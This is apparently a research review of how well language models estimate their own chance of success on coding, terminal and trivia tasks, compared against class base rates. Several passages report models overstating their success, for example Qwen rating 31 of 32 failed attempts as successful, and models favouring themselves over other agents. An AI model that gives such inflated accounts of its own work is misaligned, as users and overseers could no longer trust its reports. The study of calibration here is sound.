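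A model can't catch confident errors by declining when it is unsure, because it is confident when it makes them. *HACK* compared several ways of preventing these errors. Methods that relied on certainty worked well on errors in general but poorly on confident ones. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst. Probes of the model's internal state did better, especially when their training included extra examples of confident errors. So the internal state contained some sign of the error that the model's confidence didn't reflect.

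Another model is often a better check. Even on questions that two models both normally answered correctly, they rarely made the same errors. The overlap was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical errors. So when a model gives a confident wrong answer to a question it normally gets right, a second model that also normally gets it right will probably disagree. The first model should treat that disagreement as a reason to look the answer up, however confident it is.

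## Whether models' estimates of themselves beat the class rate

A model may have some private information about its own errors and still estimate them badly. To justify exemptions in practice, its estimates have to be more accurate than repeating the class rate would be. The Brier score measures this accuracy. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, a model that always states *p* scores *p* × (1 − *p*). With a success rate of 22%, that is 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172.

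A model that always states a figure *c* scores (*c* − *p*)² more than one that always states the class rate *p*. If it always says 77% when 22% of attempts succeed, it scores 0.172 + 0.55² = 0.474. Being 10 points too optimistic would worsen its score by only 0.01, so a model with a small bias can still beat the class rate if its estimates separate successes from failures well enough to offset this.

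### Nine contracts

Most of the recent evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests show whether an attempt worked. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Their prompt included a warning that a later failure would be a very serious mistake. They then had the models attempt the tasks.

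Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most models' predictions still separated the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't better than chance (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models generally weren't better at this, although the more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones.

In a second experiment, the models could learn from their failures. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. Its earlier decisions and results stayed in the prompt. The researchers also told it that failing on an accepted contract meant it had been overconfident and should be more careful.

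To fix the chance of success at 50%, the researchers collected 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They then used each of the 512 possible sequences of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks once. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, as would declining them all. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of $4.50 over nine contracts.

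On the ninth contract, every model's average prediction was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely lowered its predictions, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of its offers, and its profits rose.

Staying above 50% isn't necessarily a mistake after so few results. Suppose a model starts out expecting to solve 80% of tasks and gives this expectation the weight of 10 cases. If it then fails 4 of 8 contracts, it should expect to solve (8 + 4) / (10 + 8) = 67%. The models also learned nothing about the contracts they declined. GPT-4.1's failure to adjust its estimate is therefore more worrying than that no model lowered its estimate to 50%. GPT-4.1 resembles the chess players who still rated themselves above their official ratings after years of results.

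The models' decisions were sensible given their inflated estimates. If a model estimates an 80% chance of success, its expected gain is $0.80 − $0.20 = $0.60, so it should accept. Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all the decisions fitted a simple rule of accepting when the stated chance of success was above a threshold, which could depend on how much the model had earned so far. The models were also risk-averse, which explains why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's confidence led it to decline many more contracts.

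Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models didn't use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues had the models state a probability and then a decision in the same reply, so a model could fit the decision to the number it had just written.

The class rate also doesn't help a model choose between contracts. A model that put its chance of success at 50% every time would earn nothing on average. Suppose another model accepts 60% of the tasks it can solve and 40% of those it can't. It would earn 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 cents per contract offered, even if it greatly overestimated its chance of success, putting it at 90% on the contracts it accepted when the true rate was 60%.

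### A hundred software tasks

Larger programming tasks are a harder test of self-knowledge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which a model must fix or extend real software. The average task requires changes to 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model wrote a patch (a set of code changes). A second copy, which could read the patch and the surrounding code but not run anything, estimated the probability that the patch worked.

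The table shows the results, along with what each model would have scored by repeating a single figure for every task:

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average prediction | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score of its predictions | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score if told to look for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
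| Brier score for always stating the other two models' average success rate | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Brier score for always stating its own success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All three models' estimates scored much worse than the class rate. The bottom row is a slightly unfair comparison, because it uses each model's exact success rate, which can be known only after the test. But the row above it uses only the results of the other models. Gemini, for example, would have stated 31% for every task, the average of the other two models' success rates (35% and 27%), and scored 0.18 instead of 0.65.

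Even an inaccurate class rate would have matched Claude's own estimates. Claude's best score was 0.26, and it could have scored the same by estimating a 52% chance of success every time, although that is nearly twice its actual success rate.

Optimism explains only part of the loss. Gemini scored 0.65, but would have scored 0.47, which is better, if it had given its average estimate of 77% for every patch. It did worse because its estimates varied a lot, and the variation had almost nothing to do with which patches worked. Assigning 100% to 77 patches chosen at random and 0% to the other 23 would also be expected to score 0.65. GPT and Claude would have done better, too, by giving their average estimates for every patch.

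The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, the models gave a 70% or higher chance of success in 62% of their predictions about failed attempts. They gave a chance below 30% in only 11% of their predictions about successful attempts.

### Looking for bugs

Telling the models to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success lowered their average estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points. In one case, a patch that was supposed to add a missing identifier to a library's book records failed. The copy of the model with the ordinary instructions had given it an 85% chance of success. The copy told to look for bugs had given it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

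When most patches fail, lower predictions score better even if the model can't tell good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues therefore checked whether the instruction had lowered predictions more for bad patches than for good ones. It lowered Gemini's predictions by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but neither difference was statistically significant. It lowered GPT's by 12 and 11, about the same amount for both.

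Platt scaling, which recalibrates estimates by fitting a curve from stated confidence to actual success, reduced the average gap between GPT's confidence and its success rate from 42 percentage points to 1. The bug-finding instruction reduced it only to 30. But stating 35% for every patch would also have nearly eliminated the gap.

Recalibration could beat the class rate only by using GPT's weak ability to tell good patches from bad ones. If its estimates contained a signal that appeared with 58% of the good patches and 42% of the bad ones, the AUROC would be the same, 0.58, and the chance of success would be 43% with the signal and 28% without it. Using those two chances as the estimates would improve the Brier score only from 0.228 to 0.222.

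### When more information doesn't help

In Kaddour and colleagues' test, the models separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt (AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64) than after it, when they could see the finished work. With only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance, but they went the same way for all three models. Before one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, a copy estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on details it couldn't look up. A copy that saw the finished patch, which looked plausible but failed, gave it an 82% chance.

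Doubts that arose partway through a task weren't much use either. Copies of Claude that reviewed its unfinished work put its chance of success at 58% on average after a quarter of the steps and at 17% after three quarters, which was below the actual success rate of 27%. Their confidence fell slightly more on attempts that went on to succeed than on those that failed.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend when models estimated their chances of success after each step on a different set of software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They first got better at telling which attempts would succeed, then became worse at it than when they started. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than others.

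The trends may conflict because the researchers asked different things. Kaddour and colleagues told a separate copy of the model to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work. If changing the instructions can reverse the trend, a model's growing doubt or confidence is weak evidence about how the task is going.

### Self-favouring or ignorance of the rate

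A model that overrates its own work may rate other models' work lower, or it may overrate theirs too. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

GPT had succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, so both models had some reason to rate its patches higher. But Gemini's estimate of 91% was more than two and a half times GPT's success rate, so overrating itself can't be Gemini's main problem. Gemini seems not to have known how often models fail at such tasks, and a model has to know the class rate before it can apply that rate or claim an exemption from it. On questions about misbehaviour, however, Blandfort and Pawar found that models favoured themselves over AI agents in general.

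### Terminal tasks

Later results suggest that stronger models can get close to the class rate. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested one large model and two small ones on tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, such as repairing software or setting up a server. Each model predicted its chance of success from the task description alone, then made 32 attempts at each task. These are the results on the easier of two sets of tasks:

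| | GLM-5.2 (large) | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Average prediction | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Brier score of its predictions | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Brier score for always stating its success rate | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

GLM-5.2's estimates of itself were nearly as accurate as the class rate, partly because it succeeded more often. A model that predicts about 80% whatever the task will look badly overconfident if it solves 42% of tasks and fairly accurate if it solves 73%. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

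On the second, harder set of tasks, the models' success rates fell to 62%, 32% and 22%. Their predictions fell nearly as far, so their average overconfidence grew by only two or three points. Subtracting each model's average overconfidence on the first set from its predictions on the second would have given an estimate within about three points of its average success rate. Such a correction may not transfer between less similar tasks, as Moon found with trivia questions.

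The models could also use their judgment to choose among attempts at the same task, which is impossible with a class rate. When Qwen picked the best of its 32 attempts at each task, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a random choice and 85% for a perfect one. GLM-5.2 was right 65% of the time when choosing among Qwen's attempts, so an outside model again did better than the model judging itself.

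Qwen's estimates of its own success before and after the work could differ greatly. On one task, it predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, so its prediction was fairly good. But when it reviewed the attempts afterwards, it rated 31 of them as successful.

### Trivia

On short factual questions, models' estimates of themselves can beat the class rate comfortably. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions. They compared three ways of measuring confidence: a number the model stated along with its answer, a probability it gave when asked afterwards whether the answer was true, and the share of three new answers that agreed with the first. The table gives the Brier scores:

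| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Probability given afterwards | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| Agreement among three new answers | 0.057 | 0.148 |
| Always stating the model's own success rate | 0.083 | 0.074 |

Confidence stated with the answer separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. DeepSeek's estimates beat the class rate when given with the answers, but did worse than it when DeepSeek was asked afterwards about the same answers. Those later estimates were too low, averaging 78% when 91% of the answers were right.

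The models' confidence also depended on the wording of the later question. The researchers asked about the same answers in two other ways, such as requesting the chance of being wrong instead of right. Confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and up to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold in either direction. A model that exempts an answer because it is more than 80% sure might therefore not have exempted it if the question had been worded differently.

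Checking whether a model agreed with itself also missed some errors. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Claude's eight matched all three new answers, because the model repeated the same mistake each time.

These results are imprecise because there were so few mistakes, and they depend on careful marking. The automatic marking had counted several correct answers as wrong. For one question, the official answer was that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won ten Grand Slam singles titles, while the model correctly answered eight. After Meyer and colleagues checked every answer marked wrong and excluded a disputed question about the origin of French fries, accuracy rose by several points for both models. They didn't describe a similar check of the answers marked right, so they may have missed some confident mistakes.

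Easier questions don't fully explain the models' advantage on trivia. A high success rate can make an optimistic model look calibrated, but it can't produce an AUROC of 0.95. A likely explanation is that a model recalling a single fact is less confident when its memory is weak, whereas one overlooked line can make a patch fail while the rest still looks convincing.

### Training agents to predict failure

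Developers can also train a model to make better estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At every step, the model chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

Training rewarded the model according to the Brier score, so it gained most by stating its true chance of success. It attempted each training task six times, and every step was scored against that attempt's final result.

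The untrained model succeeded in 20% of its attempts. Its Brier score over the first three steps was 0.229, worse than the 0.161 it would have got by always predicting 20%. Four variants of the training improved the score to between 0.137 and 0.157, slightly better than the class rate, while the success rate stayed about the same. A model trained only to state its confidence in the right format showed no clear improvement in telling successes from failures.

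Hathidara attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the model learning how rarely it succeeds. The model's average confidence over all steps fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. But it also learned something about individual tasks. Before training, it gave exactly 50% at the first step on all 64 tasks in a separate check. Afterwards, its first estimates somewhat distinguished the tasks it would solve from those it would fail.

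The trained model still couldn't predict much about whether a particular attempt would succeed. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and found that training hadn't clearly improved the model's ability to distinguish them. The model had in effect learned narrower class rates, with different chances of success for different tasks. Those rates are useful, but someone else with the same records might have learned them too. In a second game, training did improve the model's ability to distinguish attempts at the same task, but only during the first few steps.

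### Models that give in too easily

In some experiments, models have too little confidence in their own answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then showed each model an answer from an invented second model and said how often that second model was right. They measured the first model's confidence from its output probabilities before and after this advice.

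An ideal reasoner would use Bayes' rule to combine its own opinion with an adviser's. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the model is right fall from 80:20 to (80 × 30):(20 × 70), which is a probability of about 63%. When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its earlier answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have on average. In this example, an overreaction of that size would lower the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would change its answer.

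An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, but Gemma usually switched to that adviser's answer if its initial confidence in its own answer was below about 77%. Advice that agreed with Gemma's answer had roughly the effect it should have.

Gemma was too confident, however, when it could see its earlier answer. When it also received no advice, its confidence was 21 points too high. This effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the earlier answer came from another model.

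This doesn't contradict the programming results, because nobody objected to the models' work in those tests. A tendency to stand by its own visible work might help explain why Claude Sonnet grew more confident during long tasks. It is a weaker explanation for Kaddour and colleagues' results, because in their instructions they described each patch only as a proposed patch and didn't say that the same model had written it. But the overreaction to criticism suggests that making models more willing to back down wouldn't be enough to make their estimates accurate.

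Feedback can also make models' confidence a poorer guide to their accuracy. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) asked open models to remember whether they or the user had supplied a word. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right generally had this effect. This was a memory task, so it is only weak evidence about how models would learn from failed programs.

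### Telling a model the class rate

None of the programming and trivia experiments described here gave models the failure rate of similar models before having them estimate their own chances of success. The closest is a condition in Kumaran and colleagues' study in which the model couldn't see the adviser's answer and was told only that another model, trained on exactly the same data, had a certain accuracy on these questions. Gemma's average confidence barely changed.

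The average can't show that Gemma exempted itself from the other model's failure rate. The stated accuracies ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, so they averaged 75%, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that Gemma would also get about 75% right. If Gemma had adopted every stated figure, its confidence would have fallen in some cases and risen in others, and the average would have changed little. The researchers' standard for ideal reasoning also assumed that another model's accuracy was irrelevant when its answer was hidden, which a defender of the class rate would dispute.

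A better test would be to tell some copies of a model that similar models solve 20% of a set of tasks, tell others 70%, and measure how much their estimates change. The test should also check that the estimates still distinguish between tasks. A model that replaced all its estimates with 20% would score well if the figure was accurate, but its estimates would no longer reflect any differences it could detect between tasks.

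### Hard tests and rational judges

The gap between models' confidence and their success doesn't prove that they reason badly. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2023) asks when we can fairly infer that people are irrationally overconfident because fewer of their opinions are true than their confidence implies. The 2020 draft, *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, argues that this inference often fails, because even a rational person can be expected to look overconfident on some tests.

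In one of its examples, someone draws a coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it 100 times. It is rational to be 60% confident in heads on each toss, but the coin will land heads either every time or never, so a rational judge is certain to look badly calibrated. Trick questions have a similar effect. If a tester secretly removes every true statement from a quiz, a sensible person will be confident in many false ones.

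Hard tests can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model succeeds on 20%, 50% and 80% of the tasks in three equally large sets, and can't tell which set a task comes from. Its sensible estimate is 50% for every task, which is perfectly calibrated across all three sets. But a researcher who tests it only on the hardest set will find it overconfident by 30 points, or underconfident by 30 if they use only the easiest.

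This objection partly applies to the studies of models. SWE-bench Pro is hard by design, and a model trained on text about easier tasks might reasonably give a high estimate of its own performance. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues chose half the tasks because every model had failed them, which is a little like removing true statements from a quiz. None of these studies did what Dorst recommends, which is to work out how a rational judge would score on a test and then compare real judges with that score.

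But difficulty can't explain all of the overconfidence. The models Barkan and colleagues tested were also overconfident on the full set of 1,140 tasks, which the researchers hadn't selected by outcome. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on tasks it solved 73% of the time. Gemini's average prediction before attempting the software tasks was 99%, which would be hard to justify even for a much easier set.

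A user deciding whether to check a patch wants to know how likely it is to work, and a reasonable but wrong estimate doesn't help. The Brier score measures accuracy, so the class rate still did better on these tasks even if the models' estimates were rational.

A model can also blame an overestimate on an unexpectedly hard test only if it didn't know how hard the test was. In the example of the three sets, a model that learns it has the hardest one should lower its estimate from 50% to 20%. Similarly, a model that knows that others like it solve about a quarter of such software tasks can't blame its 77% estimate on being given an unusually hard test. To justify that estimate, it needs evidence that this patch is better than most.
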